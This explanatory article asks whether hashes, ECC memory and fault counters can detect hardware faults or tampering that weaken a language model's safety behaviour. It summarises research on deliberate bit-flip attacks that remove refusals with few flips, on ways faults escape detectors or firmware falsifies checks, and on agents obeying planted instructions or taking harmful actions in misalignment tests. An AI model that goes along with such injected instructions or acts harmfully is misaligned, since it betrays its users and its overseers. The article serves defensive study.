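# Can hardware checks detect when faults or tampering degrade an AI model's safety behaviour?

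## What is checked, and what the hardware can see

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a program that multiplies and adds them to turn a prompt into a reply. Before release, developers measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests, obeys malicious instructions planted in a web page it reads, and takes harmful actions when it works as an agent with tools. Together, these rates make up the model's safety behaviour. The tests run on one set of machines, with one set of weights, one number format and one version of the software, and this combination can serve as the reference model. Copies are then run on thousands of other machines. If a memory cell on one of them loses its charge, a worn chip adds wrongly, or an intruder alters the weights, that copy starts to compute something different from the reference model.

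A hardware check is any test that a chip, or a device attached to one, can make of stored data, calculations or the machine's physical state. Such checks are old and often inexpensive. It is much less clear whether they can detect that a model has become less safe, because safety depends on the meaning of the model's outputs, which the chip processes only as numbers.

Copies of the same model do behave differently in practice. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs). *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made answers worse on some servers in August and September 2025 while other servers worked normally. One bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) that didn't belong in the reply, so some answers to English questions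 contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slight performance problems on some older machines and removed those machines from the fleet. Neither account gives refusal rates for the affected machines, and Anthropic's bugs were software errors on healthy chips, so these cases are evidence only that copies diverge and that ordinary testing can miss it.

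Safety behaviour also shares its weights with the model's other abilities, so a check cannot guard it separately. In refusal training, a late stage of training, developers show the model examples of harmful requests and reinforce replies that decline them. This adjusts the same weights that the model uses for grammar and chemistry. A change to those weights can therefore damage refusals, damage another ability such as spelling, or have no effect.

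### One request through the machine

When a user sends a prompt, an ordinary processor splits it into tokens and passes them to an accelerator, usually a GPU. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) divides the accelerator's work into two stages. In the prefill stage, the GPU processes the whole prompt, stores intermediate results in a region of memory called the key-value cache, and produces the first token of the reply. In the decode stage, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, reading from the cache and adding to it for each one. Faults or tampering can occur at several points along this path, and what a hardware check can detect differs a good deal from point to point.

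The weights are the easiest part to check. They sit in the GPU's memory and should stay constant, so anyone with a clean copy can check them by comparing hashes (short fingerprints that change if any bit of the data changes). Many memories also carry an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair or report some bit flips and count them. If these checks miss a wrong weight, it stays wrong until someone reloads the file, and the model uses it in every reply until then.

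The arithmetic units produce enormous numbers of intermediate results and discard them almost at once, and nobody has a list of the correct values to check them against. So a checker has to repeat the calculation or compare sums that should match.

ECC can cover the key-value cache because it is stored in memory, but the cache's contents are new with every conversation, so there is no known-good hash to compare them with.

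Compiled code, the translation of the model's program into instructions for a particular chip, is fixed and easy to hash, but a hash helps only if the translation was correct. One of Anthropic's bugs arose because its models computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers while Google's compiler moved some of the operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the program then got different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. A later fix exposed another fault, which gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. The faulty program would have passed a hash check because it was the program Anthropic had deployed.

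Firmware is the low-level software inside the chip and its supporting controllers, and it sits below the compiled code. Other components can measure it and sign the result. But error counts and status reports generally pass through firmware before they leave the hardware, so a compromised version could corrupt them as well as the computation.

Everything in this list is a bit, an error count, a hash or a physical signal such as power draw. Checks at the hardware level are limited to these, so they cannot detect whether the model refused to answer a question about nerve agents.

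### Faults, corruption and degradation

A fault is an event or defect that makes part of the machine deviate from its specification. Corruption is a wrong value that results, in storage or in a calculation. Degradation is a measurable worsening of the model's behaviour. Each can occur without causing the next. For example, a fault may hit an idle circuit, or a corrupt weight may leave every answer unchanged.

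The smallest corruption is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes 1 or the reverse. Arm's *When zero becomes one* describes a 2003 Belgian election in which a candidate received 4,096 unexplained votes. That number is 2 to the 12th power, the amount added to a count when the bit representing that value flips from 0 to 1.

Silent data corruption is a wrong stored or computed value for which the hardware reports no error. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from faults that are harmless, corrected, or detected but uncorrectable. They simulated defects that fix a single signal at 0 or 1 in a circuit-level model of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, using 63 small test programs. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 ended in a hang or a reported error. Roughly half of the corrupted values were incorrectly zero. Only 1.01% were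 infinities or "not a number" codes, which simple software checks are designed to catch. The simulation covers permanent defects in logic but not temporary bit flips in memory, so the proportions do not apply to every kind of fault.

It is harder to say how often this happens in the field. Tung and colleagues cite reports that silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3, and that it turned up every week or two while Google trained Gemini. These figures include only detected cases, so they are lower bounds. *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, estimates that roughly one in a thousand devices silently corrupts data, but this figure is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

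Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. Modern memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a tightly packed cell. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker repeatedly accesses one row of cells, which disturbs the neighbouring rows until some of their charges leak and their bits flip. The attacker never writes to the victim's data, so ordinary access permissions do not stop the attack. Semiconductor Engineering's *The One Bit Problem That Can Break a System* explains that the mechanisms behind accidental flips can also be used to cause deliberate ones, through disturbances of clock, voltage or light as well as memory access.

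An accidental bit flip and a malicious one can produce identical bits, but they differ in how the bits are selected. Physical conditions determine where accidental flips occur, and in Tung and colleagues' simulation they occurred least often in the high-order bits that matter most. Someone who tampers with a model can search for the few bits that have the effect they want, and can favour changes that the detector in use does not cover.

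### How much one bit can matter

Many models store and process weights in FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format. One bit gives the sign *s*, five bits give an exponent *e*, and ten bits give a fraction *m*, the mantissa. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024).

For 0.5, the sign is 0, the mantissa is 0 and the exponent field is 14, or 01110 in binary, since 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. If the top exponent bit flips, the field becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. If the lowest mantissa bit flips instead, the weight becomes 0.5 × (1 + 1/1024), about 0.5005. The first flip multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, which is a little under five powers of ten. One discussion of attacks on weights gives a figure of "16 orders of magnitude" for this kind of flip, which is correct only if the orders are powers of two.

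Other formats give other results for the same weight.

| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | 0.5 after the most damaging flip | 0.5 after the least damaging flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 32,768 | about 0.5005 |
| bfloat16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 1.7 × 10^38 | about 0.5039 |
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 1.7 × 10^38 | about 0.50000006 |
| INT8, in steps of 1/128 | no exponent | −0.5 | about 0.508 |

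An INT8 value is an 8-bit whole number that the software multiplies by a scale factor, and a single bit flip can move it by at most 128 steps. Consistent with this limit, Huang and colleagues found in fault-injection tests that models tolerated flips best in integer formats, then in FP16, then in FP32, and worst in bfloat16. FP32 and bfloat16 both have 8-bit exponents, which take up a quarter of the bits in an FP32 number and half of those in a bfloat16 number. This may explain why a random flip does less harm in FP32.

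The effect of a flipped bit also depends on its position within the number format. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the small model Phi answered 84% correctly without faults, about 63% with a flip in the top exponent bit of one intermediate value, and between 80% and 93% with flips elsewhere. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports the same pattern for faults in individual GPU instructions, where flips in the low-order bits were almost harmless and bits 30 and 31 were the most sensitive. These results all concern accuracy, and a bit could greatly affect refusals but hardly affect answers to quiz questions, or the other way round.

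### Three questions that sound alike

A group of AI safety researchers has proposed a vocabulary for these lower layers. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, introduced the idea of a substrate, which is roughly the surroundings that let a computation run and that people studying it seldom think about. The group, which has ties to the organisation Groundless, developed the idea in further posts in 2026. They describe a substrate by the programs and data it accepts, the behaviour it produces from them, the resources it has (time, memory, numerical precision) and the part of the behaviour that an observer can see through a given interface. Their definition is broad enough to include parts of the model's own architecture. For hardware checks, a narrower definition that covers number format, compiled code, firmware, chips and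 memory is enough.

The observer's interface is the useful part of the framework here, because a memory error counter and a set of test prompts are two interfaces to the same machine, and a change can be visible through one but not the other. The posts also propose scoring the similarity of two substrates by how many behaviours they share, but the score depends on what counts as a behaviour. If two copies of a model differ in one low mantissa bit, they score 0 when "behaviour" means the exact probabilities the model computes, but may score 1 when it means the most probable token for each prompt. The framework leaves that choice to the user, so it cannot settle by itself whether a change matters.

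Much confusion about hardware checks comes from the same ambiguity. "Is the model intact?" can stand for any of these:

- Did any bit or operation change?
- Did safety behaviour change?
- Is this the model that the developer tested?

The answers can easily differ. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of one weight changes the bits but will probably alter no refusal. If a server loads the wrong model, such as an older version or one that somebody has retrained to comply with everything, its bits can stay unchanged after loading even though the safety tests were run on a different model. In the case of Anthropic's compiler bug, the weights could pass every comparison with the tested ones while the replies got worse.

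Hardware can directly check whether bits have changed. It can also help establish a model's identity through signed records of what the machine loaded (attestation). It can provide evidence about safety behaviour only by inference from these two checks.

### The integrity argument

That inference is strong when its premises hold. A model's reply can be written as *y* = *F*(*w*, *c*, *x*, *r*), where *w* is the weights, *c* all the code from firmware upwards, *x* the input and *r* the random numbers that pick among probable tokens. If a running copy has the same *w* and *c* as the reference model, and the machine carries out every operation deterministically and as specified, then the same *x* and *r* must give the same *y*. The copy will refuse the same requests as the reference model and score the same on any safety test. A complete integrity check would therefore be enough to show that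 the copy behaves as the reference model does, without anyone reading its outputs. It would also carry over any defects in the original tests.

Determinism is a fairly realistic assumption. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a short program that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and gets bitwise identical results every time. Engineers have long used this property to find faulty chips by repeating a calculation and comparing the results.

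A failed integrity check does not show that a model's behaviour got worse. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small model in INT8 format, in which each bit of the eligible weights had a 3-in-10,000 chance of flipping. In a model of that size, this comes to something like 200,000 flips per trial. Only 26 trials (5.2%) ended in collapse, defined as a perplexity above 100 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text), and most stayed near normal. But when the experimenters replayed individual flips from representative collapses, they found single bits that could reproduce the collapse. *SAVE*, by Zheng, Xu and colleagues, attributes some of the resilience to activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a model's layers, which make certain bits naturally robust. An alarm that sounds at every changed bit will therefore mostly report changes that do not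 matter. This may be tolerable for weights, because reloading a clean copy is easy, but the alarm gives no basis for announcing that a model has become unsafe.

A check can also pass when safety behaviour has degraded, most obviously because it covers only part of the system. A hash of the weights can't detect faults or tampering in the arithmetic units, the cache or the code that picks the next token.

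Verifying the weights' hash at start-up also can't detect a bit that flips an hour later. This delay matters more for memory errors than for arithmetic errors. As Huang and colleagues point out, a one-off computation error affects a single pass through the model and often goes no further, while a wrong weight affects every later pass.

Rounding can also change results on healthy machines. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In FP16, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. Adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 2,050. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how this affects users. A server processes several people's requests in one batch, and the batch size determines how the GPU splits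 up its sums, so the same prompt can produce different replies at busy and quiet times. In terms of the argument, *x* is the whole batch, not one person's prompt. Some software makes results independent of batch size. Where operators do not use it, a checker that compares outputs has to allow some tolerance, and corruption within that tolerance can go undetected. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that silent corruption sometimes behaves like benign numerical noise.

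The last premise is that the checker is sound. Deliberate faults can make a chip skip a security check, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and a compromised controller can return the expected hash whatever the memory holds. Engineers can list the gaps left by incomplete coverage and bad timing and try to close them. But an untrustworthy checker produces the same report as a sound one, so detecting it requires evidence from another source.

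### Counting harmful escapes

An escape is a fault that changes the computation without triggering the detector in question. It is a harmful escape if it also worsens safety behaviour by more than a stated margin, for example a drop of five percentage points in the refusal rate. The margin is necessary because measured rates wobble from one test run to the next even on a healthy machine. For accidental faults, the quantity of interest is then

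rate of harmful escapes = fault rate × probability of escape × probability that safety worsens, given escape.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 100 faults a year that change a computation, that half of them escape detection, and that one in 200 of those escapes pushes refusals past the margin. The fleet should then expect one harmful escape every four years. All three numbers vary by kind of fault, so a serious estimate calculates the rate separately for weights, arithmetic, cache and so on, then adds the results. It also considers how long each fault lasts, since a wrong weight may affect every user of a machine for weeks, while a wrong addition may affect one reply.

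The last two terms are not independent. A detector that catches extreme values misses mild ones, so the faults that escape may be more or less harmful than faults in general. Experiments also often report the terms in the reverse order, starting with whether a fault does harm and then measuring whether it escapes. Huang and colleagues tested a check that generates the first token of a reply twice and compares the results. It caught 82.2% of the injected faults that reduced accuracy. If accuracy stands in for safety, the remaining 17.8% is the probability that a harmful fault escapes. Multiplying this by the overall probability that a fault does harm gives the same product. Most of the missed faults had already corrupted the cache. Both attempts read from that cache, so they could produce the same wrong token.

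Of the three terms, the probability that safety worsens has the least data behind it, and averages can hide harmful faults. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found that random faults barely changed the average success rate of planted instructions against agents, but one particular fault, replayed across the whole test, raised the rate from 31% to 43%. Averages over random faults don't apply to tampering, because an attacker who can choose the fault will choose one that escapes detection and does harm. Both probabilities then approach 1, and the only remaining unknown is how often an attacker gets the opportunity.

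## How hardware faults and altered weights change safety behaviour

Most fault experiments on language models record only whether an answer is still correct. Rubey and colleagues came closer to testing safety behaviour directly. They studied agents, which call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped for the whole task. They chose two flips because the error-correcting codes in current GPUs can repair one, but this leaves open whether the hardware would have reported two. The tools and everything else outside the model worked normally.

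### Random faults in agents

The experiment covered 218 tasks from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, the model writes commands for smart-home devices. In AgentDojo, an agent does jobs such as handling messages and payments, and an attack succeeds if the agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. In Agentic Misalignment, the model faces invented situations where it can choose to act harmfully. Each task had 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted ones, for a total of 6,814 runs. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, with Qwen3.8-27B and IBM's Granite4.1-30B for comparison.

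Many of the faults that had any effect were easy to notice. In what the paper calls a token storm, the model repeats a single token until it reaches its length limit. This happened in 11.3% of faulted AgentDojo runs with Qwen3.6, 4.8% with Granite and 1.3% with Qwen3.8. No agent recovered, because the output contained no valid action and the benchmark then ended the run.

Agents sometimes recovered from malformed tool calls, in which the model asks for an action in a form the tool can't accept. An agent could see that nothing had changed and try again, or check its call against the tool's specification and correct it. Recovery rates were 24.4% for Qwen3.6, 25.9% for Qwen3.8 and 3.3% for Granite. The rate of malformed calls ranged from 2.3% for Granite to 61.4% for Qwen3.8, but Qwen3.8's high rate probably has little to do with faults. Qwen3.8 completed more AgentDojo tasks with faults (57%)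 than without (51%), which would be surprising if faults were spoiling most of its work. The paper doesn't give the rate of malformed calls in runs without faults.

Faults also made outputs longer. On HomeBench, the average output grew by about half, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens, while accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. Across the three benchmarks, faults increased output by 38%, and runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the extra tokens.

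A few faults made the model's actions wrong but left them valid in form and the model fluent. Examples include a misread number, an unjustified update to a transaction, and a report escalated to the wrong place. A program that checks only whether a tool call is well formed would miss all of these errors.

The safety results, averaged over many different faults, look like this:

| Model | AgentDojo attacks that succeed, clean → faulted | AgentDojo tasks completed | Harmful actions in Agentic Misalignment |
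|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% → 32.5% | 56.0% → 52.3% | 33.3% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% → 3.0% | 51.0% → 57.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% → 49.7% | 32.0% → 28.4% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

To exclude runs in which the fault broke the agent, Rubey and colleagues based the attack figures only on clean and faulted runs where the agent did the user's task correctly and received the planted instruction. Otherwise, an agent stuck in a token storm would count as perfectly secure because it can't follow any instructions. In the runs they compared, random faults made almost no difference on average to whether agents obeyed planted instructions.

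The paper's most important result is that a single replayed fault raised attack success from 31% to 43%. The researchers took one random two-bit fault that had led to a successful attack, and ran the same damaged copy of Qwen3.6 on all the AgentDojo samples. On the tasks set in the workplace chat program Slack, attack success rose from 57% to 92%. Meanwhile, the share of user tasks that the agent completed went from 56% to 58%, so measuring only task completion would not have revealed the damage.

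The researchers selected this fault because it had already caused a failure, so it shows that such faults exist but not how common they are. They don't state how many samples the replay used or whether they repeated it. If it used 100 independent samples on each side, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 points or more about one time in 13. The Slack result is harder to attribute to luck, although the researchers singled out that group of tasks for its particularly large effect.

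The flat averages are only weak evidence that hardware faults don't degrade safety, because they could easily hide a minority of dangerous faults. Suppose one random fault in 50 raises attack success by 12 points and the other 49 do nothing. The average would rise by about a quarter of a point, while the averages in the experiment moved by 0.2 to 1.6 points in both directions. Since each faulted run used a newly drawn fault, the main experiment can't separate a few bad faults from ordinary variation between runs. Replaying each of several hundred faults across the whole benchmark would separate them.

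The reasonable conclusion from the Agentic Misalignment figures is that nobody yet knows whether faults make harmful behaviour more or less common. Harmful actions by Qwen3.6 rose by nine percentage points, and the share of runs that an automatic classifier judged harmful rose from 38.9% to 46.7%. Both measures fell for the other two models. The paper doesn't give run totals for this benchmark, but the percentages fit 54 clean runs and about 90 faulted runs per model, which also agrees with the stated number of runs per task. With those totals, a difference as large as Qwen3.6's would occur by chance about one time in four, and the 5.6% for Qwen3.8 and Granite would be three clean runs out of 54. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from the normal variability of agents.

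### Where random faults enter

Soft errors are temporary faults, caused for example by radiation or unstable voltage, that leave the device undamaged. Studies of these errors give a better idea of how a flipped bit leads to a bad answer. They measure accuracy rather than safety, but they cover many more faults.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of models that were solving mathematics problems or writing code. They varied the bit error rate, the chance that any given bit is wrong, from 10^−12 to 10^−4. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights holds about 1.3 × 10^11 bits, so an error rate of 10^−11, which they give as typical of data-centre memory with error correction, means about one wrong bit in the whole model. A rate of 10^−9 means about 130 wrong bits, and 10^−7, which they associate with chips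 running at reduced voltage to save power, means about 13,000.

The researchers sorted the bad answers into four types: fluent answers with faulty reasoning, answers that drifted into another language, answers that stopped early, and meaningless strings of tokens. Faulty reasoning dominated at the lowest error rates. In mathematics, the other types appeared gradually as the rate rose, until meaningless strings dominated. The change was much more abrupt in code, where faulty reasoning dominated up to a rate of 10^−9 and every bad answer above that rate was meaningless.

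The mildest corruption is the most likely kind on a well-maintained machine, and it tends to produce the errors that are hardest to recognise. Drift into another language is easier to spot, but it doesn't show whether the hardware is at fault. In 2025, software bugs at Anthropic put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers on chips that were working properly.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* tests six small models by flipping bits in the registers that GPU instructions use, so it includes faults that never touch a weight. With one fault, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced at least one wrong token, and with eight faults, 85.6% did. If each of the eight faults independently had a 21.7% chance of causing such a failure, the expected figure would be 1 − 0.783^8, or 85.9%, so the faults seem to have acted almost independently.

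Crashes made up a growing share of the failures as the number of faults rose, because a crashed run can no longer return a wrong answer. The crashes came mainly from damage to the integers a GPU uses to compute memory addresses, since an invalid address stops the program. Damage to floating-point calculations more often caused silent corruption. In one example, a bit flip changed an intermediate value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37.

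The position of a flipped bit affects the rate of silent corruption more than the rate of crashes. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit value silently changed the output in up to about 24% of runs, while low-order flips did so in less than 1%. Low-order flips still caused crashes in roughly 17% of runs. An operator would therefore notice many of the faults that don't affect accuracy, but fewer of those that change the model's output.

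The two studies seem to differ on which part of the model is most vulnerable. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell earliest and most sharply when they corrupted the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, or the MLP layers, which process each token separately. In the instruction-level study, the most vulnerable part was the final layer, which turns internal values into a choice of token. The difference may come from how the studies measured vulnerability. Wen and colleagues applied the same error rate per bit to each part, and MLP layers hold more than 60% of the weights in most of their models, so those layers received many more flips. The other study measured how often the final output changed once a given part had produced a wrong value, and no later steps can mask an error in the final layer.

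Huang and colleagues found that faults did more damage while the model was reading the prompt or producing its first token than later in the reply, and that a model's early layers could partly correct errors. The timing could matter for safety because a refusal usually begins in the opening words, and the rest of the reply follows from them. But the tests covered reasoning, multilingual understanding, mathematics and code, not harmful requests.

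### Deliberate changes to weights

Deliberately chosen bit flips can make a model comply with harmful requests while barely affecting its general ability, but random faults rarely do such selective damage. In the first attack of this kind on safety-trained language models, 5 to 25 flipped bits made ten open models comply with 80% to 98% of harmful requests, with little effect on their general ability. When the attackers flipped bits on a physical graphics card, five models complied with 69% to 91% of harmful requests. In *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), three flips cut the refusals of LLaMA-2-7B by 86%, while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on harmless tasks. Once the weights are altered, the user doesn't have to disguise a request or add anything to it. In the *Rotated Robustness* experiment, by contrast, roughly 200,000 random flips left most copies of a small INT8 model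 working almost normally.

Most of the early results concern FP16, but operators often quantize models (convert their weights to a format with fewer bits) before deploying them. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2025) compares FP16 with INT8, INT4 and FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully after 0, 25 and 150 deliberate bit flips, as judged by one automatic classifier.

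| Format | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 13.2 / 86.8 / 84.9 | 4.4 / 79.2 / 93.1 | 5.7 / 91.8 / 86.8 |
| FP8 | 14.5 / 13.2 / 57.2 | 3.8 / 3.1 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 17.0 / 66.7 |
| INT8 | 17.6 / 51.6 / 86.2 | 5.0 / 25.8 / 74.2 | 5.7 / 32.1 / 79.9 |
| INT4 | 16.4 / 84.3 / 84.9 | 6.3 / 41.5 / 84.9 | 8.2 / 80.5 / 81.1 |

Both 8-bit formats slowed the attack considerably. It eventually succeeded against the INT8 models, while FP8 resisted it best, and the attack never succeeded against Llama-3-8B in that format. INT4 offered much less protection, and for two of the three models it was nearly as weak as FP16 after 25 flips. This differs from random faults, which models tolerate best in integer formats. The reason INT4 does worse than INT8 is not obvious, since flipping the top bit moves a weight by the same share of its range in both.

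The good result for FP8 covers only one kind of attack, which failed within 150 flips. Zahran and colleagues found that success varied a good deal between versions of the attack, so a better version might do more damage. They also measured harmful answers without reporting general ability, so a low rate of harmful answers could mean that a model had become more cautious or less coherent. After five flips, for example, the INT8 version of Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 3.1% of requests, down from 17.6% when intact.

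The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the classifier. Zahran and colleagues used three classifiers. For the FP8 version of Llama-3-8B, before any bits were flipped, two of them classified about 3% to 4% of the answers as harmful, while the third classified 59.7% as harmful. That gap is larger than many of the effects in the table. A clean and an altered copy can still be compared if the same classifier scores both, but an absolute rate means little unless the classifier is named.

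Zahran and colleagues also tested whether quantization would repair FP16 models that had lost their refusals after 150 flips. Conversion to either 8-bit format barely changed the rates. Llama-3.2-3B went from 84.9% to 83.6% in FP8 and 84.3% in INT8, while Phi-4-mini stayed at 86.8% in FP8 and rose to 89.3% in INT8. INT4 reduced the rates to 39.6% for Llama and 62.3% for Phi, still far above the 16.4% and 8.2% of intact INT4 models. An operator who quantizes a corrupted file therefore still has a corrupted model, and comparing it with a fingerprint of the original weights won't reveal the corruption, because a properly quantized copy wouldn't match either.

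Besides removing refusals, an attacker may want to make a model bad at its work without making it sound broken, as Xu and colleagues set out to do. After 50 bit flips, an INT8 version of LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 7.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 65.7%. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the naturalness of the text at 61.1 out of 100, down from 66.0. An earlier attack, GenBFA, reduced accuracy to zero, but the naturalness score also fell to zero because the model wrote gibberish. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberate flips can change both agents' final outputs and the tools they call.

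### Why refusal can be fragile

Changing a few bits among a hundred billion can remove one behaviour and leave the rest alone, partly because refusal training is short compared with the training that comes before it. RealSafe-R1-7B, for example, had about 15,000 safety examples. Refusal training teaches the model to recognise harmful requests and turn them down, but the knowledge needed to answer them is still in the weights. An attacker therefore only needs to disable that step and doesn't have to teach the model anything.

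In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested how widely a model spreads this step over its weights. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without safety training to see which ones made it refuse. For the safety-trained model RealSafe, they used 100 harmful requests that RealSafe refused and its counterpart answered. Copying all the MLP weights restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 8.

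The difference is clear, but the comparison is not quite even, because MLP layers hold far more of the weights in this kind of model and copying more weights would probably transfer more behaviour. The researchers avoided most of this problem with a finer comparison, dividing the MLP layers into equal blocks of four. The block covering layers 8 to 11 did best on its own, with 13 refusals. It was also the first block chosen in all six step-by-step searches, across two pairs of models. However, the blocks interact in complicated ways. Six of the seven together restored 64 refusals, and adding the last one reduced that to 61.

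The same copying also transferred unwanted refusals. With all the MLP weights copied, the model refused 33 of 100 harmless requests. So the weights that produce refusal in this model also produce over-refusal, and damage to them might make the model refuse fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones. Either change would affect its safety test results, but most safety researchers would worry only about the model refusing fewer harmful requests.

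Other work finds that refusal is more concentrated within the model. Earlier studies reviewed by Zong and colleagues trace it to a single direction, or a small family of directions, in a model's internal activations. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report that individual neurons can control whether a model refuses, based on tests of seven models with up to 70 billion parameters.

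Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, come closest to linking this research to hardware faults. They set 0.19% of the weights in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to zero, choosing weights that mattered more for safety than for ordinary tasks. The altered model then failed to refuse 53% of harmful requests, while its accuracy on a small general benchmark fell from 52.2% to 51.6%. When they zeroed 2.95% of the weights, the failures rose to 91%, but the damage was less selective, and accuracy fell to 47.1%.

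This experiment is suggestive but has two weaknesses. It counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, even if the reply is incoherent rather than harmful. It also includes no comparison with randomly chosen weights, which Karamat and Chamon leave to future work. They warn against reading the result as a measure of vulnerability to bit flips, since 0.19% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 13 million weights, and a practical fault attack would have to work with very few. The successful attacks with 25 flips or fewer must depend on more than the removal of safety-related weights. A likely reason is that zeroing a weight only removes its contribution, while flipping one exponent bit can make the weight thousands of times larger, so that its effect swamps that of nearby weights.

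Concentration also helps to explain why random faults seldom have this effect. If the relevant weights make up 0.19% of a model, a fault in one random weight has about a 1 in 500 chance of hitting them, and most of those hits would be too small to matter. Concentration doesn't explain the fault that Rubey and colleagues replayed, because these studies all concern refusal, and resistance to planted instructions may depend on other parts of the model. An agent that obeys a malicious message has failed to distinguish its user's instructions from someone else's, and the message usually doesn't ask for anything obviously forbidden.

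### Three classes of effect

The changes in these experiments fall into three classes, according to what happens to general ability and what happens to safety.

Visible breakdown includes token storms, gibberish, crashes and invalid tool calls. Users complain about it, and simple software can recognise most of it. It can cause harm when an agent stops halfway through a task, but it can also make a model look safer than it is, because an incoherent model doesn't give criminals usable instructions. Comparisons of harmful-answer rates between an intact copy and a damaged one therefore need to exclude these cases first, as Rubey and colleagues did.

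A model with a broad loss of ability still writes normally but makes more mistakes. The model with 50 flips that failed nine out of ten mathematics problems is an extreme case, and the faulty reasoning in Wen and colleagues' mildest tests is a more ordinary one. Readers may not notice the loss, since each wrong answer looks plausible, but a routine benchmark with known answers will reveal it if it is large enough. Safety may suffer as well, but a measured drop in ability already gives the operator a reason to take the machine out of service.

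In a selective loss of safety, a model gets worse at refusing harmful requests or resisting planted instructions, while its general ability stays about the same. The attacks that need 25 or fewer bit flips reliably cause this kind of loss. Among random faults, the only good candidate is the replayed fault on AgentDojo. A short benchmark may miss a moderate drop in ability, so some losses that researchers describe as selective may be broader.

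Faults that degrade only safety behaviour are the hardest to detect because the usual warnings don't occur. Ordinary users still get good answers, and people who ask for dangerous help and receive it have no reason to complain. A victim of a planted instruction may notice the stolen data or missing money, but will probably blame the attacker's message rather than the server's memory. Ability benchmarks give normal results, as do checks for valid tool calls, repeated tokens or unnatural text. Only a test of safety behaviour shows the loss, and it has to run on the affected machine, after the fault, with enough cases to separate a real change from noise.

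Inspecting the damaged bits also doesn't show whether safety has degraded. In Rubey and colleagues' experiment, every fault consisted of two flipped bits in one weight. Some faults caused token storms, many had no noticeable effect, and one made the agent much easier to hijack.

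## Error-correcting memory and fault counters as detectors

In memory with ECC, the hardware checks each block of data against extra bits, called check bits, whenever it reads the block. A GPU rereads most of a model's weights for every token it produces, so a flipped bit in a weight is usually checked within a fraction of a second. The usual kind of code, called SECDED ("single-error correction, double-error detection"), can correct one wrong bit per block and detect two, but it isn't guaranteed to correct or detect three.

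### A code small enough to check by hand

Take four data bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and four check bits, *p*, *q*, *r* and *t*. When the hardware writes the data, it chooses the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- group P: *a*, *b*, *d* and *p*
- group Q: *a*, *c*, *d* and *q*
- group R: *b*, *c*, *d* and *r*
- group T: all eight bits

For the data 1011, the check bits are 0100. When the hardware reads the block, it counts the 1s in each group again. A flipped bit makes the count odd in every group that contains it, and no two bits belong to exactly the same groups. For example, *b* is the only bit that belongs to P, R and T but not Q. If exactly those three counts are odd, the hardware flips *b* back.

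Two flips leave the count in group T even but make at least one other count odd. No single flip can do that, so the hardware reports an error it can't repair. Three flips make the count in T odd, as one flip does.

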